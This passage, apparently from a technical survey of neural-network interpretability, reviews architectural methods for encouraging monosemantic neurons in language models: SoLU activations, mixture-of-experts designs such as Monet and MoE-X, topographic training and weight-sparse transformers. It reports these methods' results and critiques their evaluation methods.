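A ReLU and a limit on energy were enough to separate factors in small networks. Language models are much larger and have far more features. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which attention layers move information between tokens and alternate with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Most of the neurons with activation functions are in the feedforward layers, so monosemantic neurons are most likely to form there. Researchers have tried to encourage such neurons by changing the architecture, without adding a penalty or reward for selectivity to the loss.

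### An activation function that suppresses weak signals

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function. The usual one in language models, GeLU, multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) multiplies it by the neuron's softmax share, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

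SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Suppose three neurons receive the inputs 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which are 84%, 11% and 4% of the total. Multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of 3.38, 0.23 and 0.04. The first output is about 15 times the second, although the first input was only twice the second.

This puts features that are spread over several neurons at a disadvantage. A feature with its own neuron, with inputs 4, 0 and 0, keeps 96% of its strength. If the same feature is spread evenly over two neurons, the inputs are 2.83, 2.83 and 0. The input vector has the same length as before, but the output vector (1.37, 1.37 and 0) is about half as long.

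The SoLU activation function seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but it lowered performance to that of an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Matching the ordinary model's performance would take roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalization after SoLU. This step subtracts the layer's mean activity from every neuron and divides the result by the standard deviation. They trained models with and without SoLU, ranging from 1 layer to 64 layers (50 billion parameters). With the extra normalization, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training was less than 1% slower. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, but performance on most tasks differed little.

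### What people could interpret

To test interpretability, Elhage and colleagues looked at 60 neurons from each model at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, one researcher spent a minute or two reading roughly 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

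In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 of each type, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may stand for more sophisticated concepts that take longer than two minutes to recognise.

"Softmax Linear Units" also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU. That model's share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model, so the normalization may account for some of the improvement.

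The team later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about this test, because a neuron's strong activations show little about what it does when it is weakly active. Bricken and colleagues therefore examined the full range of activity in their later work.

### How superposition gets past the activation function

Weak activity matters here because the extra normalization amplifies it. One can see this by continuing the three-neuron example:

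| | Feature on one neuron | Same feature on two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 4, 0, 0 | 2.83, 2.83, 0 |
| After SoLU | 3.86, 0, 0 | 1.37, 1.37, 0 |
| Length after SoLU | 3.86 | 1.94 |
| After normalization | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| Length after normalization | 1.73 | 1.73 |

After the normalization, both versions of the feature are equally strong, so spreading it over two neurons is no longer a disadvantage. The normalization cancels the softmax denominator, because dividing all neurons by the same number doesn't change the normalized result. The model therefore computes exactly what it would if each neuron applied x × exp(x) on its own. The neurons suppress each other only in the values that researchers read before the normalization.

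Strong activations still outweigh weak ones because the exponential remains. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this creates two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present, while features in superposition have a large effect only when the dominant ones are absent, since the normalization then enlarges the small activations.

Part of the evidence comes from a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After the normalization, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and unblinded, but the difference was large.

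The claim that SoLU causes little or no loss of performance is therefore true only of the version that allows superposition to return. That version is useful because its strongest activations are easier to label, but its neurons aren't monosemantic over their full range. Someone who examines only the activity before normalization could also wrongly conclude that they have found all the features.

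The 30–50% loss without normalization better indicates how much a language model loses when superposition is suppressed, but it may be too high. The team first added the normalization because they thought it might fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. They now attribute at least part of the recovery to superposition, but easier training could account for some of it.

Larger models also use some of their extra neurons for more specific features. Elhage and colleagues saw several neurons "split" as models grew. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. If the list of useful features grows with the model, giving each one its own neuron takes a lot of width.

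### More neurons without more calculation

Mixture-of-experts models add width with little extra computation per token. They replace a feedforward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token. Only the few highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. The connections inside each expert can still be dense, unlike those in weight-sparse models.

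Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that routing each token to a few experts is equivalent to using a single wide layer in which the neurons of all unselected experts are zero. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, two of them active, the layer has 16,384 neurons but calculates only 4,096 per token. The work on toy networks predicted that dedicated neurons would add little calculation if a model could skip the inactive ones, and expert routing is a practical way to skip most of them.

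The computer still has to store all the experts, and the router has to choose among them before any of their neurons respond. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds that routing can make training harder and limit what the model can express.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, measured the effect on superposition in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and restore them. They compared a dense network, which uses all its dimensions for every input, with networks that divide the same dimensions among experts:

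| Network | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network stored the most features per dimension. The expert networks stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and more experts meant less superposition. The dense network also had the lowest loss no matter how rare the features were, but the gap narrowed with more experts.

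The paper suggests that expert models may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", but in its toy networks this depended on whether memory or calculation was held equal. At equal total size, and so equal memory, the expert networks had a higher loss, though they used only a quarter or a fifth as many dimensions per input. In some even smaller networks with equal *active* size, and so the same amount of calculation per input, adding experts lowered the average loss.

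Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean that a feature has little superposition, whether or not it lines up with a neuron. Even by that standard, 461 of 1,000 experts from networks with ordinary starting weights had no speciality, meaning that they did not represent any feature monosemantically.

They also describe an expert model that has no superposition as long as the number of features present at once stays within a fixed limit. It has a separate expert for every possible set of present features. With 100 features and at most five present, that would take about 75 million experts, so the number of experts explodes just as the number of neurons does in a code with one neuron per combination.

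### A quarter of a million experts

An ordinary mixture-of-experts model has so few experts that each one handles many topics. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses 262,144 experts per layer to try to give each one a single meaning.

Building experts from interchangeable parts makes large numbers of them practical, because the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts. In one version, each layer has 512 bottom halves and 512 top halves, and every pairing counts as an expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144. But the layer has just 1,024 separately trained parts, and experts that share a part can't specialise independently. The router also scores the two halves separately. If one of its heads selects bottom halves 3 and 5 and top halves 8 and 9, all four pairings become active, even if only two are relevant.

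A second version of Monet splits the experts into left and right halves, and it performed better. Park and colleagues compared it with dense models of nearly the same total size, using the architecture of Llama and the same 100 billion training tokens. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Parameters (dense / Monet) | Dense, no examples | Monet, no examples | Dense, five examples | Monet, five examples |
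|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 46.3 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 48.4 | 47.8 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 52.0 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 55.0 |

Monet was 0.6 to 1.7 points worse, despite having slightly more parameters. It doesn't save computation either, because to run efficiently on hardware it calculates all the parts for every token and multiplies the unselected ones by zero.

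Some of the evidence for monosemantic experts comes from individual examples. One expert responds to the names of US states, another to "Bay" in "Bay Area", and a third to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Other evidence comes from removing groups of experts. When Park and colleagues removed the experts associated with Python from a Monet trained on code, the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts fell by 30.6 percentage points, while the share for five other programming languages fell by 1.1 points on average. In another model, removing the 4.1% of experts most associated with toxic text lowered a toxicity score on toxic prompts from 0.80 to 0.66 and left the benchmark average unchanged.

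These results are useful because removing knowledge cleanly is one reason to want monosemantic units. They show that Monet separates broad subjects well, but an expert that responds to several unrelated things within Python could still pass these tests.

### Choosing the quietest experts

Yang and colleagues compared Monet with their own design, MoE-X, by training small language models on written records of chess games. The text never shows the board, but researchers can work out the position from the moves and check whether any neuron's activation corresponds to a property such as which piece is on a given square.

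The main measure, coverage, is the F1 score of the neuron that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. An F1 score is 1 if a detector finds every true case and raises no false alarms. A second measure, reconstruction, is how well one can recover the board from the neurons.

MoE-X has eight experts, two of them active. Unlike an ordinary expert model, it uses ReLU in its experts and a router that favours the experts expected to have the fewest active neurons. Running all the experts to count their active neurons would lose the computation saved by using only two, so the router estimates the count. If one treats an expert's weights as random draws, the input to each of its D neurons is roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected number of active neurons is then D × Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An expert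 with 2,048 neurons should have 1,024 active if μ is zero, but only about 325 if μ is −σ.

With the same number of active parameters in every model, the results on chess were:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GeLU | 0.356 | 0.608 | 0.213 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 | 0.215 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 | 0.216 |
| Monet, top and bottom halves | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.210 |
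| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 | 0.212 |
| Ordinary experts (Switch) | 0.424 | 0.734 | 0.212 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 | 0.211 |

SoLU and Monet were designed to be more interpretable, but they scored lower than the plain dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts depend on each other too much because of how its router combines routing scores. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Monet, since it scores neurons and Park and colleagues make their claims about experts.

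The ordinary expert model already had nearly all of the improvement in coverage. ReLU experts account for most of the remaining improvement in reconstruction, which rose from 0.734 to 0.829 when ReLU was the only change. The average number of active neurons fell from about 4,091 to 166. The special router added another 0.011 to reconstruction. But ReLU alone didn't help the dense model, so these results support combining width and activation sparsity more than using either alone. Even in MoE-X, coverage was 0.428, so most properties had no closely matching neuron.

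MoE-X's loss was not visibly worse than the dense model's, but the two were matched only in active parameters. MoE-X had four times as many feedforward neurons in total. It also had the advantage of starting from a trained dense model's weights.

Yang and colleagues then trained larger models on ordinary text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Lower is better:

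| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 22.8 | 32.7 | 49.9 | 44.4 |
| Switch small | 180 million | 18.4 | 27.6 | 45.2 | 38.9 |
| MoE-X small | 180 million | 19.4 | 28.1 | 43.8 | 42.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 354 million | 17.2 | 24.3 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| Switch medium | 555 million | 15.4 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 34.7 |
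| MoE-X medium | 555 million | 14.8 | 21.3 | 35.0 | 35.2 |

MoE-X beat GPT-2 in every comparison, but it had about 50% more active parameters and many more in total. Switch is a better baseline for judging how much the interpretable design reduces performance. The small MoE-X did worse than Switch on three of the four sets of text, and the medium one did better on two and worse on two, so any loss was small.

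The interpretability test had another language model describe each of 1,000 randomly chosen features, then use the description to predict which passages activated the feature. The small MoE-X's features were about as easy to describe as those of GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and the medium MoE-X's features were easier.

### Single neurons in ordinary expert models

Ordinary experts do well on chess, so the expert models that developers already use might also have more monosemantic neurons. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared 12 models, some expert and some dense, on 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX (a typesetting language) and ordinary text.

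For each concept, they trained a linear readout on only the k neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with and without the concept, with k ranging from 1 to 64. If a single neuron does as well as a group, the concept probably has a dedicated neuron. This was often the case in the expert models. In dense models, single neurons did clearly worse, and the readouts improved as neurons were added.

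Total size doesn't seem to explain this. OLMoE has about 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, and its neurons scored better than those of OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion. Sparser routing was also associated with better scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about a sixteenth of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which activates a quarter.

However, the method favours expert models in some respects. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, and reported the score of the best expert in the best layer for each concept. This leaves out cases of the concept that the router sent elsewhere, though it hides no false alarms, because an expert's neurons don't respond to tokens it doesn't receive. Using only routed tokens can also make the test easier. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain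 the concept, a readout that always predicts the concept has an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 if half of them do.

The test sets also shrink as routing gets sparser. An average expert in the Qwen model would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens collected for a concept, and a quarter of those, fewer than 80, would be held out for testing. With many experts to choose from, a few will score well by luck on so few tokens. This could explain part of the trend with sparsity, though probably not the whole difference between expert and dense models.

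### Experts, paths and combinations

Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts perform tasks that can be described in words, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. A language model wrote a label for each of several hundred experts, and most labels had F1 scores above 0.8 when a second model used them to predict which passages activated the expert. The first model based its labels on the passages where each expert had the largest effect, so this test shares a weakness with the one for SoLU neurons.

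They checked the labels with new prompts written to activate particular experts in OLMoE. The targeted expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts meant for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. This is lower than the 87.5% expected for a randomly chosen expert, since OLMoE uses 8 of its 64 experts per token.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, studied six mixture-of-experts models and reached a different conclusion. They consider single experts polysemantic and find clearer meanings in a token's path, the sequence of top-scoring experts it passes through. In one model, tokens that took the same path through nine layers had similar meanings even in different languages, such as "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents.

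With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so it isn't surprising that such fine categories are coherent. A path is also a combination of experts, so paths can be monosemantic even if each expert has many meanings.

Experts that each look monosemantic can still carry extra meanings in combination. A comment on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post about a project that builds on Monet with many tiny experts, explains how. Suppose one expert alone means "dog", another alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Two experts then carry three meanings, and anyone who reads them separately will mistake a bird for a dog and a cat. Training to predict the next token rewards such codes if they lower the loss. The project's author plans to look for them by checking whether pairs of experts carry information that neither carries alone. So far the project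 has trained only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and its author says it has not yet demonstrated monosemantic experts.

### Organised neurons that stay mixed

Placing neurons that respond to similar things near each other, as in parts of the cortex, does not necessarily make them monosemantic. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, imposed a similar layout on image classifiers by arranging units on a grid and adding a penalty to the loss, α Σ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖², which pulls the weights of neighbouring units i and j together.

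For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that responded most to it. They copied the units' activity from an image of that class into the network while it processed a different image, and compared the effect on the output with that of 16 random units:

| | No penalty | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect relative to random units | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.79 |
| Monosemanticity score | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
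| Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

The most responsive units gained influence over the output, but individual units became no more selective. The stronger penalty lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The groups were only 6% closer together on the grid than in the ordinary network, so the term "clusters" overstates how tightly they were grouped.

The score is 1 for a unit that responds to one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all 100. A unit that responded equally to 34 classes would score 0.234. Like the class selectivity index, the score is low for a unit that responds only to fur, so it could miss some improvements. Ranka and colleagues also applied the penalty to the output weights of attention layers. The units there have no activation function of their own, so little pushes features to align with them.

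## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

The methods in the last section changed how neurons respond or which ones run. Another approach is to limit each neuron's connections. In an ordinary, dense transformer, a feedforward neuron reads from every dimension of its input vector and writes to every dimension of its output vector, so the model can spread a concept thinly over thousands of dimensions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which almost all weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and spreading a concept out uses up connections that the model needs elsewhere.

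Weight sparsity also gives meaning to single dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that carries each token's information through a transformer. Every layer adds its output to this vector, whose dimensions, called channels, have no activation function of their own. The vector's axes are arbitrary in a dense model but not in a weight-sparse one, because almost any rotation would turn zero weights into nonzero ones. People can therefore hope to interpret single channels, as they can neurons.

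### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and all learned to predict the next token of Python code. Two versions of GPT-4 wrote the code, which totals about 35 billion tokens. Some of it is deliberately simple and repetitive.

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept the same share of weights in every matrix, usually reducing it from 100% to its final value over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, counting biases and the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

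The training also limited activations, though much more mildly than weights. It kept only the largest quarter of the activations wherever a layer reads, writes or computes, and set the rest to zero. Adding some activation sparsity to the weight sparsity helped, but too much gave a worse combination of capability and interpretability.

The models kept one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It stores which tokens often follow each other so that the sparse weights don't have to, and nobody needs to decipher it.

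### Interpretability as circuit size

There is no agreed list of the features in Python code, so Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the size of circuits. A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with 3 nodes and 2 edges.

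The team wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model must predict whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the fewest nodes that could reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token, with all other nodes frozen at their average activity. The interpretability score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in the resulting circuits.

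This score doesn't measure how many features a neuron responds to. A circuit could be small even if its neurons also served several other functions, so the researchers also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each.

### How the model closes a string

The simplest of these circuits closes strings. A Python string that opens with a double quote has to end with a double quote, and the same goes for single quotes. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, divides its work into four steps:

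1. One residual channel marks single quotes and another marks double quotes.
2. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer turn these marks into two new signals. One channel becomes positive for either kind of quote. Another becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer copies the type of quote to the end of the string. In attention, each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The better a key fits the query, the more of that token's value reaches the current token. This head uses the "any quote" channel as its key and the "which quote" channel as its value, so it skips the text in between and fetches the type of the opening quote.
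4. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

If *s* is 1 when a single quote is present and *d* is 1 when a double quote is present, the two new channels carry roughly *s* + *d* and *d* − *s*. This is the square code from the first section rotated by 45 degrees, where each neuron mixes both variables. Both channels still have an obvious meaning, since the first shows whether there is a quote and the second shows its type. Whether they count as monosemantic depends on the list of features.

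The circuit is close to a complete account of the task. It works when the rest of the model is frozen, and the model fails when the circuit is removed. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of the two neurons and two attention channels. The channel that carries the copied type also keeps the same meaning across all the training data. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose it as an especially clean example and say that not all nodes are like this.

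Even here, the description is incomplete because it treats the attention head's query as a constant. Replacing the real query with a constant raised the loss on the training data by 0.000026, while removing the query raised it by 0.000147. The constant therefore accounts for about 82% of the query's effect on the loss.

### A mistake predicted from the circuit

The circuit for closing lists is stronger evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict errors. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens. A later head checks whether this average is high enough to indicate a nested list, which needs two closing brackets.

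For a fixed number of open brackets, the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single open bracket among 10. As predicted, the model mistook long nested lists for flat ones, and it mistook a flat list for a nested one when a comment before the list contained an unmatched bracket. Dense models of similar capability also misread long lists, so they may use a similar method.

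This circuit is much less tidy, though. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description omits 59 other attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance.

### The frontier between capability and circuit size

The team's main comparison was between a sparse and a dense model with about the same pretraining loss. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at every level of task accuracy the team required. The nine-edge circuit is not typical, since the average circuit in the models they used to study scaling had very roughly 500 to 4,000 edges.

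These models had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and up to about a billion weights in total. With the total fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the pretraining loss, so the models became more interpretable but less capable. With the number of *nonzero* weights fixed, widening the model made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss. Larger models therefore improved the whole frontier, the set of best available combinations of interpretability and capability.

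Extra zeros can help because the position of a nonzero weight carries information. Choosing which L of N weights are nonzero takes about L log₂(N/L) bits, plus a little over one bit per nonzero weight. For a million nonzero weights, the exact formula gives:

| Total weights | Share that is nonzero | Bits of position per nonzero weight | Nonzero weights per neuron, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
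| 10 million | 1 in 10 | 4.7 | 1 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 11.4 | 0.10 |

The last column assumes a fixed number of layers, so a hundred times as many weights means ten times as many neurons. A wider model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them for a person to read. The monosemantic neurons that each computed the AND of two features were an extreme case of this, since nearly all the information in that layer was in the choice of which two inputs each neuron was connected to.

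The nonzero weights also have to be in good positions. When Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random from their toy networks, the loss rose considerably. The transformers described here instead keep the weights that grew large during training.

Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it did not improve the frontier. One possible explanation is that a model with a fixed number of connections has to use each one for more purposes as it learns more, but the experiments don't test this.

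Width can compensate for activation sparsity too. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small models with dense weights on children's stories, 28 with a strict limit on the number of active neurons and 7 without one. According to the formula they fitted to the losses, a model needs only about 2.3 times the width to make up for cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8. Matching a model with no limit took more width. Their main model, with 8 active neurons per layer, had to be eight times as wide as an ordinary model to reach a similar loss. Its neurons were much easier to describe. Another language model used the descriptions to predict when a neuron was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

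### Why sparse models need so much compute

Weight sparsity reduces capability at a fixed size and also increases the compute needed. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability.

They don't divide this factor among its causes, but a rough calculation suggests that most of it comes from multiplying zeros. Suppose a sparse model has a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero. If the computer processes the zeros like any other number, each token takes as much computation as in a dense model with a billion weights, which is 1,000 times as much as in a dense model with a million weights and 100 times as much as in one with ten million. The reported factor is therefore about what we would expect if a dense model needed one to ten times as many weights as the sparse model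 has nonzero ones. If so, the sparse model uses each nonzero weight at least as efficiently as a dense model uses each of its weights.

Skipping the zeros is hard on current hardware. According to the paper's appendix on systems, graphics processors do most of their work in matrix units, which need solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in these units but only about 60 trillion outside them. A program that skips zeros in irregular places usually can't use the matrix units. If it skipped 999 of every 1,000 multiplications but ran on the slower units, it would be at most about 60 times faster, rather than 1,000. Gao and colleagues still found the slower units more efficient when less than 1% of the weights were nonzero. The matrix units can skip zeros in one regular pattern, two in every group of four, but this at most doubles the speed.

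Better chips would not completely close the efficiency gap between sparse and dense models. Connecting any input to any output takes extra wiring, which leaves less room on the chip for arithmetic, so the researchers think unstructured sparse models can never run as efficiently as dense ones.

Other parts of the penalty come from the training method:

- A zeroed weight can return at any step, so training calculates updates for all weights, including the zeros.
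- The optimizer keeps running averages for every weight. Discarding most of these averages made training noticeably worse.
- Training starts with a dense model, although some schedules that removed weights within a few steps reached a similar final loss.
- Many neurons end up permanently inactive, and the method probably doesn't search efficiently for the best positions of the nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues chose to experiment quickly instead of building faster software, and they consider most of these training problems solvable. If training finds poor positions for the nonzero weights, part of the capability that sparse models lose at fixed size comes from the training method, not from a limit on what sparse weights can represent.

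For hardware, the researchers suggest combining weight sparsity with expert models, which skip calculations in large blocks that processors can handle well.

### Nodes that kept several meanings

Sparse weights did not make the models fully monosemantic. Concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks. This was much less pronounced than in dense models.

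Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the polysemantic nodes. A model may do better with a small amount of superposition across groups of a few nodes than with purely monosemantic ones. This would fit the toy network trained on fourth powers of the error, where each function used its own small group of shared neurons. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow. They have thousands of channels, while the separate models that researchers train to extract features often have millions of units. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, and more width would eventually remove the polysemantic nodes only if the second is correct.

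Some nodes also carry information in how active they are. The bracket circuit, for example, has a node with three activation levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. The team tested how well the circuits worked if every node could take only two values. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally did better on this test. But at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights did better, the reverse of the result for circuit size. Removing connections may therefore lead a model to encode more information in the strength of each activation, which makes the circuit smaller without making every node simpler.

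### Circuits that pruning can invent

The 16-fold difference depends on the algorithm that prunes a model down to a circuit. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

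Drori then tested the algorithm on a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a male character and "when" after one about a female character. There was no reason for the original model to contain a circuit for this, but pruning found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Removing many nodes at once can evidently create a behaviour, because the algorithm chooses which nodes to remove.

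Pruning also changed what some nodes represented. One node was active for male names in the full model but for female names in the pruned one. In another test, the task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The prompts used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could pass by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Pruning often produced a circuit that failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% in those cases.

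Part of the problem is normalization, which rescales activity before the output. Pruning reduces this activity, so normalization amplifies what remains, and a few nodes can produce an effect that originally required many. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average value. Using the average may be more faithful, but it gave larger circuits in Drori's models. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit damages the full model, and they acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests. These problems concern pruning and don't show that sparse training fails. Dense and sparse models went through the same pruning, so the comparison between them may still hold, but nobody has yet repeated it with a more faithful method.

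Sheng and Fu (2026) found a related problem when they compared a dense model with a 75% sparse one in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. The two models seemed to use mostly the same attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

### What a single weight does

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules to describe those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

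To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss. Restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 25%, and the rule could apply to no more than half of the text. The strictest test repeated this on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably. The percentages of nonzero weights that passed were:

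| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (about 99% zeros) | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories (about 98% zeros) | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia, dense, 70 million parameters | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The first model comes from Gao and colleagues and the next two from Drori. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share their architecture and training data. Individual weights in dense models are harder to describe partly because they usually have less effect, but weights in sparse models were easier to describe even among weights with similar effects.

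The absolute numbers depend heavily on the test. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the results by up to about 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. The rules also use only nearby tokens, so they can't express conditions such as "inside an open string". The percentages may therefore underestimate how many weights have a clear role.

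Some weights have more specific roles than the neuron they feed into. One neuron in the Python model responds mostly to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, compared with 2,048 in a dense model of the same width. Separate weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. Someone could call the neuron monosemantic, meaning "number", and still learn more from its connections.

### Starting from a dense model

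Because of the compute penalty, Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, and to use sparse models to explain dense ones.

For the second purpose, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and that of an already trained dense model before every attention and feedforward layer. They trained the bridges to translate accurately in both directions. They also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trained the hybrids' predictions to match the dense model's. Without the hybrids, a bridge could translate activity well on average but lose details that later layers need.

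The team tested bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they changed the sparse model's "type of quote" channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also shifted the dense model's prediction in the right direction, but less strongly.

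With bridges, the dense model keeps all its capability, but people again depend on a second model whose explanations may be incomplete. The second model also takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest training it only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception.

A later method gets sparse weights from a dense model directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each of the 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 with the product of two sparse matrices. They then trained the remaining nonzero weights briefly and compared the result with a model trained sparsely from the start:

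| Method | Nonzero weights | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 26.8 million | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, then brief training | 26.8 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
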